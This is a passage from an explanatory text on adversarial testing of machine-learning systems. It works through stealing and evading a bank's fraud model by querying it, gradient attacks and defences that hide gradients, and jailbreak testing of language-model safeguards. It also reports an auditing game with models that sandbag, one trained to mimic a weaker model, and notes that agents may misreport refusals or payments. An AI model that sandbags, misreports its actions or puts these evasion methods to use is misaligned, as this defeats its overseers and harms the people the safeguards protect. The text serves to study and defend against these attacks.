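The method's weakness is that attacks are not guaranteed to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues note that targeted attacks in particular often fail to do so, and Liu and colleagues add that results get worse when the substitute and target have different architectures or work on different kinds of data. When the two match well, attacks can succeed almost every time. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports a 97.9 per cent success rate on film reviews against a text classifier with a built-in defence.

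### Copying the fraud model

Testers can extract the bank's model by treating each score as an equation in its weights and b. Suppose that they can submit any values for the 100 features to a copy of the model and that the service returns the raw score s. They first send a payment with every feature at 0, which makes w·x equal 0, so the score is b. They then send 100 more payments, each with a different feature at 1 and the rest at 0. Each score is b plus one weight, so they subtract b to get the weight. After 101 queries, the testers have all 100 weights and b exactly, provided that the service doesn't round its scores.

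No real payment looks like these, and the bank might reject them. The testers could then use any 101 payments, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others. If the service returns a probability p instead of the score, as logistic regression does, they first recover the score by computing ln(p / (1 − p)).

Now suppose the service answers only "allow" or "block". The testers bisect between a blocked payment and an allowed one until they find a payment that the bank only just blocks, which takes about ten queries. Say the payment's score is 0.04, which the testers can't see, and every feature is near the middle of its range. They raise one feature to its maximum. If the answer changes, the boundary lies above the starting value, and otherwise it lies below. They then halve the interval nine times to locate the boundary to within 0.001. A feature with a weight of 0.1 has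 to fall by 0.4 before the payment passes, while a feature with a weight of 0.2 would have to fall by only 0.2. From these distances, the testers can tell that the second weight is twice the first.

At ten queries per feature, testers need roughly 1,000 queries for 100 features. This gives them every weight, and b, up to a common scale. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, so testers can't determine the scale from labels, and a fraudster doesn't need it. The method fails for a feature whose weight is so small that no value in the feature's range changes the decision, unless the testers find a starting payment closer to the boundary.

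A fraudster can change only 30 of the 100 features. The other 70 add a fixed amount to the score, so the fraudster needs to find just the 30 weights and that amount.

| The service returns | Features the attacker can change | What the attacker learns | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 100 | All weights and b, exactly | 101 |
| "Allow" or "block" | 100 | All weights and b, up to a common scale | About 1,000 |
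| Raw score | 30 | 30 weights and the fixed amount, exactly | 31 |
| "Allow" or "block" | 30 | The same, up to a common scale | About 300 |

A limit per card changes these results. The ring with 200 stolen cards has 1,000 attempts, more than three times the 300 it appears to need, but it gets only five per card, and each card has a different fixed amount. With labels, it would lose each card halfway through a bisection and have to start again with another fixed amount. With scores, the first attempt on a card would reveal the fixed amount and the other four would reveal a weight each, so eight cards and 38 attempts would be enough. The combination of bare labels and a limit per card therefore protects the bank, and a test on a copy without that limit would overstate what the ring can do.

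In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted logistic-regression models trained on public datasets. When the models returned probabilities, extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. A bisection method that used only labels needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many. Another method trained a copy on the labels and chose each new batch of queries where that copy was least certain. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99 per cent of inputs.

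The researchers also attacked Amazon's prediction service, using their own models as targets. One extraction took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost $0.15. Equation-solving does not work on decision trees, because they return the same confidence for whole regions of inputs, but a search method recovered a tree from the BigML service using 1,150 queries.

Larger models take more queries to copy. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that equation-solving usually takes one to four queries per parameter and that the attacker must know the model's architecture. At that rate, a network with a billion parameters would take billions of queries. But an imperfect copy may still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy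 to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the model's training data. Doing the same directly through the service would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### Recognising training records

Membership inference needs far fewer queries, often one per record. The tester submits a complete record, such as a payment known to be fraudulent, and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. The tester repeats this for many records, producing a guess for each.

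A tester who sees only the model's labels knows only whether the model was right. Suppose a model is right on 99 per cent of its training records and 95 per cent of other records. A tester who guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model is right will classify 99 per cent of the training records correctly but only 5 per cent of the others. If the two groups are equally large, 52 per cent of the guesses will be correct, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

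The attack fails when a model makes similar errors on training records and new ones. The bank's model has only 101 adjustable numbers, and if it learned from a million payments, hardly any single payment will have had a detectable effect on them. Models that store training examples can reveal far more. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable handwritten digits from the outputs of kernel logistic regression, which computes its answers by comparing the input with selected training records.

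Testers also need to know which records were in the training data to count the correct guesses and set the threshold. An attacker may have to estimate these things, but a tester can ask the developer for a list of the records. Scoring the attack therefore requires outside-the-box access, even though the attack itself uses only queries.

### Why a report must state the query budget

An attack's success rate means little without the number of queries it was allowed. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 16.5 per cent of pictures with 50 queries and on 89.5 per cent with 1,000. Depending on the query budget, a report could present the same model under the same attack as fairly safe or almost defenceless. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) makes the budget part of its definition of an attack and counts an attack as failed if it has not succeeded when the budget runs out.

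The average number of queries can't replace the success rate, because researchers often calculate the average from successful attacks only. With a limit of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump averaged 164 and ADBA 163, but HopSkipJump succeeded on about a fifth of the images and ADBA on more than nine-tenths.

A realistic query budget depends on what limits the attacker, which may be money or the service's own rules. Ilyas and colleagues mention a service for detecting indecent images that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, their targeted attack would have cost about $28 with scores and $6,500 with labels. Where the service's rules limit queries, an attacker can pay for a higher tier or use several accounts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), on copying language models from their outputs, found that the measured strength of a defence depended directly on the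 budget assumed, and proposes giving an attacker at least as many queries as a legitimate user. *Fair ASR* (2026) recommends counting calls to the target as the main budget, partly because every black-box method has to make them and outsiders can count them.

Logging queries can also help reveal attacks, since many send long runs of similar inputs. Bisection on the bank's model, for example, would produce series of payments that differ in one feature by ever smaller amounts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Blacklight, a defence that compares incoming queries with recent ones, caught six older attacks in at least 95 per cent of runs, after 2 to 11 queries. A modified version of the team's own attack escaped it every time, so such monitoring stops known methods more reliably than new ones.

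A useful report entry would therefore state the query budget, what each answer contained, how many accounts or cards the testers used, and whether monitoring was on. Without these details, "The testers recovered the fraud model" could describe 101 queries to an unguarded copy that returned scores. The bank needs the details to decide whether to hide the scores, limit the queries or watch the logs.

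### What queries do not reveal

Extracting a linear model reveals everything about its decisions, but with more complicated models, testers see how the model behaves only on the inputs they try. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model with M features, each with K possible values, has K to the power of M possible inputs, so thirty features with ten values each give 10³⁰. Tramèr and colleagues measured how well their copies matched the original models on held-out data and 10,000 random inputs. A copy could agree with the original on all of these and still lack a backdoor that responds to one rare combination of feature values.

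The search algorithms cope with such numbers by looking only near a chosen input for a kind of failure that someone has defined, so they can't find a failure nobody thought to define. At the bank, every search starts with one blocked payment and tries to get it through with small changes. None of these searches would show that a thief could split a large purchase into twenty small ones, each of which the model has good reason to allow. Similarly, the makers of the phishing pages mentioned earlier had cropped or blurred them, but a tester who permits only tiny changes to each pixel has excluded cropping from the search.

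Outputs also give little information about what caused a fault. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, explain that a fault may lie in the design or implementation of either the data or the model. With n possible faults in the data and m in the model, there are n × m possible combinations, and they think changing variables and watching the results is generally an ineffective way to find the right one.

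Suppose testers find that the bank's model allows almost any payment made at three in the morning. The training data may have contained too few night-time frauds, the staff who labelled it may have missed them, or the code that turns a payment into features may be reading the wrong time zone. Any of these faults would produce the same answers to the same queries. The testers can report the behaviour and suggest a cause, but they need the training data or the code to confirm it. If the fault is in the time zone, retraining the model on more night-time frauds will not fix it.

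## White-box tests that use the model's internals

Testers with white-box access can look for a model's weaknesses in its internals instead of inferring them from its outputs. For a simple model like the bank's fraud filter, they can answer most questions using the gradient alone. Larger networks require several methods, some of which can give misleading results.

### One step along the gradient

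Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input so that the loss goes up. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every feature moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss.

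For a fraudulent payment, the loss rises as the bank's score falls, so the attack lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Suppose the bank blocks a payment with a score of 0.4. If all 100 features shift by 0.05, the score drops by 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5, to −0.1, and the payment passes. But the fraudster controls only 30 features, so a report that gave only this result would describe an attack that no fraudster could carry out. Shifting those 30 features by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.15, to 0.25, and the payment stays blocked. To get it through, each of the 30 must move by more than 0.4 / (30 × 0.1) = 0.133.

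The direction of the shifts matters as much as their size. If each of the 100 features moved by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically change by only about 0.05, a tenth of the change from following the gradient.

In a linear model, a single step does the most damage possible within the limit. In a neural network, the gradient may change over a shift of ε, so the method is an approximation, but it often works. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a neural network that read handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

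### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the overall limit ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any input outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. At the bank, testers can define this region to match what the fraudster can change. The 70 fixed features keep their original values, and the other 30 stay within ε of their original values and between 0 and 1.

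Suppose the bank switches to a neural network in which raising one feature by up to 0.03 lowers the score, but raising it further brings the score back up. The one-step attack moves the feature by the full 0.05 and overshoots. With steps of 0.01, PGD reaches the lowest score after three steps and then stays within 0.01 of that point, because the gradient changes direction there.

PGD can still get stuck at a point where every small step weakens the attack, even though a stronger attack exists elsewhere. Testers therefore run it from several random starting points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points in a region around individual images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network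 that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They acknowledged that an isolated input with a much higher loss could exist in the region, and the experiment did not test changes outside it.

The same paper turned the attack into a defence called adversarial training. The developer looks for the weights that minimise

the average over the training data of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

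where the maximum covers all permitted changes δ. In practice, PGD finds a harmful change to each training example and the model learns to classify the altered version correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network was right on 46 per cent of images under the strongest white-box attack and on 64 per cent under black-box transfer attacks. Testers who tried only the transfer attacks would have overstated its accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points.

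### When a defence hides the gradient

A gradient attack may fail because the model is robust, or because the gradient no longer gives a useful direction. Suppose the bank rounds every feature to the nearest 0.01 before calculating the score. A tiny change to a feature usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the one-step attack changes nothing. Testers who ran only that attack would report no successes. But shifting each of the 100 features by 0.05 in the right direction still lowers the score by 0.5, because 0.05 is exactly five rounding steps. Testers can find these directions by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

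*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) names this problem "obfuscated gradients" and describes three forms of it, with a countermeasure for each.

| Form | Why the gradient misleads | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, or numerical errors corrupt it | Run the system as normal, but replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
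| Stochastic gradients | The defence changes the input or the network at random, so each calculation gives a different answer | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Repeated processing makes the system behave like a very deep network, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control | Rewrite the problem in terms of other variables with a usable gradient |

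"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose developers claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. The six kept an accuracy of only 0 to 9 per cent when each defence was used alone. The attacks stayed within the limits that each developer had set, so the original claims were wrong. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, kept an accuracy of 47 per cent.

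Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

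The bank's rounding would produce the second sign. A black-box tester who raised each feature by 0.05 and compared scores would recover the weights, while a white-box tester who trusted the zero gradient would make no progress. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a conclusive test, although it misses some cases of gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the signs might not cover every case.

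### Designing the attack around the defence

Standard attacks can fail even when a defence is weak, so testers use adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of the particular defence. Suppose the bank adds a detector for payments unlike a customer's earlier ones. An attack that lowers only the fraud score may produce strange payments, which the detector catches, and testers might conclude that the detector works. In an adaptive attack, they would search for a payment with both a low fraud score and a low strangeness score.

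Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences researchers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still got around all 13 recent defences they chose, even though most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence.

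Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, which made the output jump when the input changed slightly and left no useful gradient. Where a loss was hard to differentiate, the team sometimes did better with a black-box search, even though they had the weights. No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Testers who report only that they ran PGD therefore provide weak evidence of robustness. Readers need to know how the testers fitted the attack to the defence and what else they tried, which earlier papers had usually left out.

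In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The tests allowed the attacker ample computing power and were designed to show whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so anyone rating such a weakness still has to estimate the effort.

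No defence yet fully protects models against adversarial examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works in experiments, but scales poorly to large models, does not protect against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, and loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing provides provable guarantees, but they usually cover only changes smaller than those an attacker could make without people noticing.

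### Changing the values inside the network

In a latent-space attack, testers split the network into an early part f₁, which turns the input x into activations h = f₁(x), and a late part f₂. They then search for a small change δ to the activations that makes f₂(h + δ) give the wrong answer.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons to attack the activations. Networks often represent general concepts in their later layers, so some failures, including backdoors, may be easier to find there than among the inputs. The search takes less computation because the gradient passes through only part of the network. Attacking activations also suits language models, because testers can change activations by small amounts but can't do the same to words and symbols.

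A successful latent-space attack does not show that an attacker could cause the failure, because there may be no input that produces the altered activations. The fraud experiments with blended variables had the same problem. A failed search is more informative. If no change within the limit makes the late part of the network fail, then no input whose activations stay within that limit can make it fail. But this holds only if the search covered the worst case, and hidden gradients can cause it to miss that case, as they can in any other gradient attack.

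### Retraining to reveal dormant abilities

A model may keep abilities that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning large language models on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid their safety training. Testers can look for such abilities directly by fine-tuning the model.

Some real attackers can also retrain the model as the testers do. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights have leaked or been published, and some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service. If nobody outside the company can retrain the model, the test measures what the model is able to do, but the model's safeguards may still keep customers from using that ability.

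When a model shows an ability after retraining, testers need to determine whether it already had that ability or learned it from the retraining. Any capable model will learn something from thousands of worked examples. If the ability appears after only one or two examples, the model more likely had it already. Even then, testers should retrain a harmless model in the same way to see how much it improves.

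### Reading the activations

Interpretability tools help testers work out what a network represents internally. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as its input. To build one for deception, testers collect examples of honest and dishonest statements, run them through the model and record the activations h. They then train the probe to compute

p = σ(v·h + c)

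where v and c are the probe's own weights and offset, and σ turns the result into a probability. This is the bank's fraud model again, with activations in place of payment features. The testers check the probe on examples that it has not seen and then apply it to the activations from the test they care about.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box tests with sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to its user. Suppose testers want to show that a model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. If they can only query the model, they can only collect examples in which conservatives and liberals get similar answers. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal.

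The argument requires that no classifier can detect the information, but one failed probe shows only that this probe, trained on these examples, could not detect it. Even when a probe shows that a model represents a user's politics, the model may not use that information in its answers. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and still under development. Researchers have fully worked out how networks perform some simple tasks, but nobody has shown how to scale this kind of analysis to a whole large model.

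### What code and training data add

Some faults are easiest to find in the code or training data. If the bank's filter allows almost any payment at three in the morning, testers can check the code for a time-zone error and the training data for a shortage of night-time frauds. They can also search the data for signs of poisoning. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked.

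Examining the training procedure can reveal problems before anyone observes them in outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, the company's News Feed gave an emoji "reaction" five times as much weight as a "like" when ranking posts. Its data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned about it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the weighting earlier might have asked the company to justify it.

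But neither the data nor the code determines what a finished model does. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on choices made elsewhere in development. Finding few night-time frauds in the data therefore doesn't prove that the bank's model lets such frauds through, but it does give the bank a reason to test payments made at three in the morning.

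### An auditing game with hidden underperformance

Researchers can test how well these tools work together by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025. Anthropic, AISI and the safety research organisation FAR.AI then ran a harder game inspired by it, adding harmless decoy models to test for false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this second game and its results. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test.

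A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability, unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, although the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It had the weights but did not know how the red team had trained the models.

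In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different instructions and build probes. It could not use gradients or retrain the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for both models that were sandbagging and at no more than 50 per cent for the harmless ones.

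| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Suspicion, phase two | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Maple | Harmless; switches between languages | 91% | 49% | Right |
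| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

The blue team lost both phases. After the first phase, it had judged only one model correctly and recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit for release. The red team had trained Cedar to copy the output probabilities of a smaller model, so its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Changing the instructions did not help, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. Reading transcripts also produced false alarms. An AI tool that analysed them treated Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 per cent as a possible sign that the model was aiming for a middling score.

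The probes did better, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them. They indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks, more strongly than in any other model. However, double negatives also triggered them in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team could not tell those false alarms from a real signal. A validation check showed that the probe did not work on Oak, so the team rightly ignored that probe. The conditions also favoured the probes, because the rules barred the red team from training its models directly to defeat them.

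Retraining was the most effective method. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer from a stronger model and measured how much each improved on that task. Cedar improved so much that the team became almost certain it was sandbagging. The team had no time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking exercises, where Oak would have improved by about 35 percentage points. It lowered its suspicion of Oak instead. Training on other tasks did not expose a model that held back on only one.

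Harmless models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. After the game, the researchers tried the method on noughts and crosses, and most models rose to nearly 100 per cent after a single example. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from the example. The method was therefore better at removing hidden underperformance than at identifying which models had it.

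The game had only one blue team and ten models for the final and an easier trial game, so it cannot give reliable detection rates. In the trial, the sandbaggers were less carefully disguised and the harmless models had no odd habits. Black-box methods caught one of the two sandbaggers there and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues also caution that retraining may unlock a model with a planted trigger more easily than one that hides its abilities for reasons of its own.

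### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. For example, some use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that a tester with the weights could compute directly. They add that testers should have white-box access even if customers will only see inputs and outputs, because testers find more problems with it.

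Testers with the weights can also send queries, so the extra access never rules out a test. But testers have limited time, and the weights help more with some models than with others. Having the weights saves 101 queries with the bank's filter, and it changed the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by 18 points. Gradients give a smaller advantage with language models. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on these models unreliable. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks come from people writing prompts, but they argue that gradient searches find a different kind of failure, strings of apparent gibberish that no person would think to try.

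A practical objection to white-box tests is that testers should imitate real attackers, who use cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues made this case in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders cannot read such a system's weights or freely query it, and they cannot change each feature separately because the features depend on one another. Changes that need no knowledge of the model are more practical.

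This is a good reason to test crude attacks first and to rate a weakness lower if only someone with the weights could exploit it, but a weaker reason to withhold the weights from testers. The lack of known cases may partly reflect how hard it is to tell from an altered input how it was made. Attackers can also compute gradients on a substitute model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and then transferred. Attackers without gradients may reach the same result more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would run much the same search, but try changes at random and keep the best one.

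Dependencies between features limit what an attacker can change, whether or not he computes gradients. Testers can build these limits into the projection step of PGD, although this becomes difficult when the features depend on one another in complicated ways. For the bank's payment with a score of 0.4, the resulting minimum shift of 0.133 applies to every thief, including one who knows nothing about gradients.

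Cen and Alur defend black-box access on other grounds. They call it the minimum for a meaningful audit because queries provide evidence about the specific model people will use, while data and code don't establish how that model behaves. Black-box tests also cost less, reveal fewer trade secrets and work on any model with the same kinds of input and output, so auditors can standardise them. The secure arrangements described earlier reduce the concern about secrets, but not the difference in cost.

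Much of the disagreement comes from what each side wants to test. One of Cen and Alur's main examples is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. Auditors compare the rates at which the software selects different groups, which they can estimate from a sample. With 10,000 queries, the estimate will usually be within about one percentage point. Security testers look for the worst case. If a model fails on one input in a billion, 10,000 random queries have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the failure, while an attacker who knows where to look needs only one query. Cen and Alur's framework includes both average and worst-case requirements, and they say the access auditors need depends on the requirement.

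Cen and Alur go too far when they write that an AI system's answers in a black-box audit are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice, unlike those of human recruiters, who may misreport their preferences to an auditor. Cedar is a counterexample because it gave worse answers in the test than it could give with its trigger. The claim holds only if the model treats test inputs like any others and the developer has not tuned it to pass. Cen and Alur list protection against such manipulation as future work.

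They also accept that black-box access is not always enough, for example when auditors need to judge a developer's intentions, but they think auditors often do not need access to the whole training process. Developers may offer more access if the rules presume that a model does not comply, because they then have to provide enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. If the rules presume compliance until an auditor shows otherwise, developers have little reason to provide more evidence than the rules require.

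## Testing safeguards on language models and agents

A language model can reply to the same message in many ways, some harmless and some not, so testers can't check its replies against one right answer, as they can for each payment in the bank's test. To test the model's safeguards, they need a list of requests it should not fulfil, a judge to decide whether a reply fulfils one of them, and a measure of how much effort the attack took.

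Testers also need to know which safeguards they are attacking, because companies use several at once. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, describes the layers that limit help with hacking. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model checks the replies in them and blocks those that are high-risk. The company can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly request such help, and vetted security professionals can apply for looser limits. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can stop an answer partway through.

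### Success on one request and on many

An attack on a single request succeeds if the reply gives help that the developer's policy prohibits. Testers write a rubric for each request, listing what a reply must contain to count as a failure of the safeguards. Searching the reply for refusal phrases is not enough, because a model may refuse and then answer anyway, or agree and produce nothing useful.

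A universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each one. Testers measure it by applying it to a list of requests and calculating the share of replies that meet the rubric. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, adds a comparison with a model that has no safeguards. If that model answers 40 of 50 prohibited questions correctly and a jailbreak gets 38 correct answers from the protected model, the safeguards have barely reduced the number of correct answers the attacker can get. If the jailbreak gets 50 replies but only five are correct, the attacker has gained little, even though the success rate is 100 per cent when every reply counts as a success.

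The distinction between the two kinds of success matters because of how attackers would use a model. OpenAI reasons in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a person trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it is less worried about one reply that gets past one filter. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because, once the attacker has done the hard work of finding it, each further question takes hardly any extra effort.

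OpenAI notes that a user can complete a harmful task by combining steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts. Even a good list of prohibited requests would miss this, and a judge who sees one reply at a time would pass every step. Testers have to attempt the complete task to find this failure, much as the bank's testers would have to try splitting a large purchase into small ones.

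Testers can often check what an agent did instead of interpreting its reply. For example, if the bank introduces an assistant that reads customers' messages and can pay their bills, testers can try to make it send money to the wrong account, then check the payment record to see whether they succeeded. The assistant's own account is weaker evidence, because it may report a refusal after making the payment or report a payment it never made.

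### From plain requests to graded replies

Testers begin by sending the prohibited requests undisguised. If they skip this step, they may credit a jailbreak with answers the model would have given to a plain request. AISI found that some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Testers also send harmless requests on the same subjects, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score.

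Human experts then pose as attackers. They try known techniques first, study how the system responds and adapt. Four private organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI had grey-box access through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Ordinary customers don't get this feedback, so experts who have it should find weaknesses sooner. Hours of effort with and without this feedback are therefore not directly comparable.

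Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can. Typically, one language model writes an attack, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the score to write the next attempt. The query-based searches described earlier use the same loop, but they change numbers instead of sentences. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a family of such attackers, including one called GPT-Red, and gave them GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see.

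The searches can require a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that one part of the Astra campaign took about 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent processors, or nearly 23 years on a single one. That estimate covers only the model under attack, not the attacking and helper models. The campaign combined repeats of old jailbreaks, systematic variations on them, and searches for new methods. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) on the benchmark OpenAI used. The searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that made Astra help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations.

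Cheaper automation may eventually make expert hours a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, an attacker mainly needs queries, computing time and accounts, and testers should record those along with the hours people spent.

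Testers need to grade the replies they collect. There may be many thousands, so a language model often acts as the first judge. Its mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the judge finds all of them, but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures. It will report about 30 successes, two-thirds of them false. People with the relevant expertise therefore need to check the apparent successes, along with a sample of the apparent failures in case the judge missed any successful attacks.

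Finally, testers check whether a jailbroken model can still do the attacker's work. A jailbreak can make a model produce prohibited text but leave it reasoning badly, for example by forcing it into an awkward form of conversation. In the Astra tests, OpenAI first assessed how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak unlocked. If it unlocked some, testers ran the jailbroken model on part of ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, and then on the full benchmark to see how much ability it had lost. They used the result to rate severity.

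The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met these criteria. Astra may still have given them prohibited answers, because a jailbreak that produced prohibited text but severely impaired the model would have failed the second check. OpenAI's own automated searches had found some jailbreaks that worked at least in part.

### How long experts take to break safeguards

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. It compares systems by how long this takes, which varies enormously. Its best-known comparison is of two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, and tested on requests for help with biological misuse.

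For the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public, and the model then complied with 98 per cent of the requests. For the second, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new attack, which got 89 per cent compliance. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert.

This is good evidence that the second set of safeguards was harder to defeat. It does not show that safeguards in general improved 40-fold in six months, because AISI chose two models and one heavily defended subject for this comparison. Its other comparisons show how much the result depends on that choice.

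| What AISI compared | Less protected case | Better protected case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| Two kinds of request to one model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Models with public and private weights | 20 minutes (public) | 5 hours (private) |

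The third row shows that a single rating for a whole model can be misleading. The same product's safeguards withstood attack for five hours on one subject and 10 minutes on another, partly because developers build some filters for a single category of misuse. Developers also find it easier to block subjects with few legitimate uses. Models with public weights are especially hard to protect, because anyone can retrain them or switch off the filters, and the developer cannot fix copies that other people already have.

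Expert time is a limited measure because it depends on who the experts are, what they already know and how much the developer tells them. Independent teams might take widely different amounts of time, which a single search would not reveal. AISI also cautions that compliance is not the same as risk. Its compliance rates do not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

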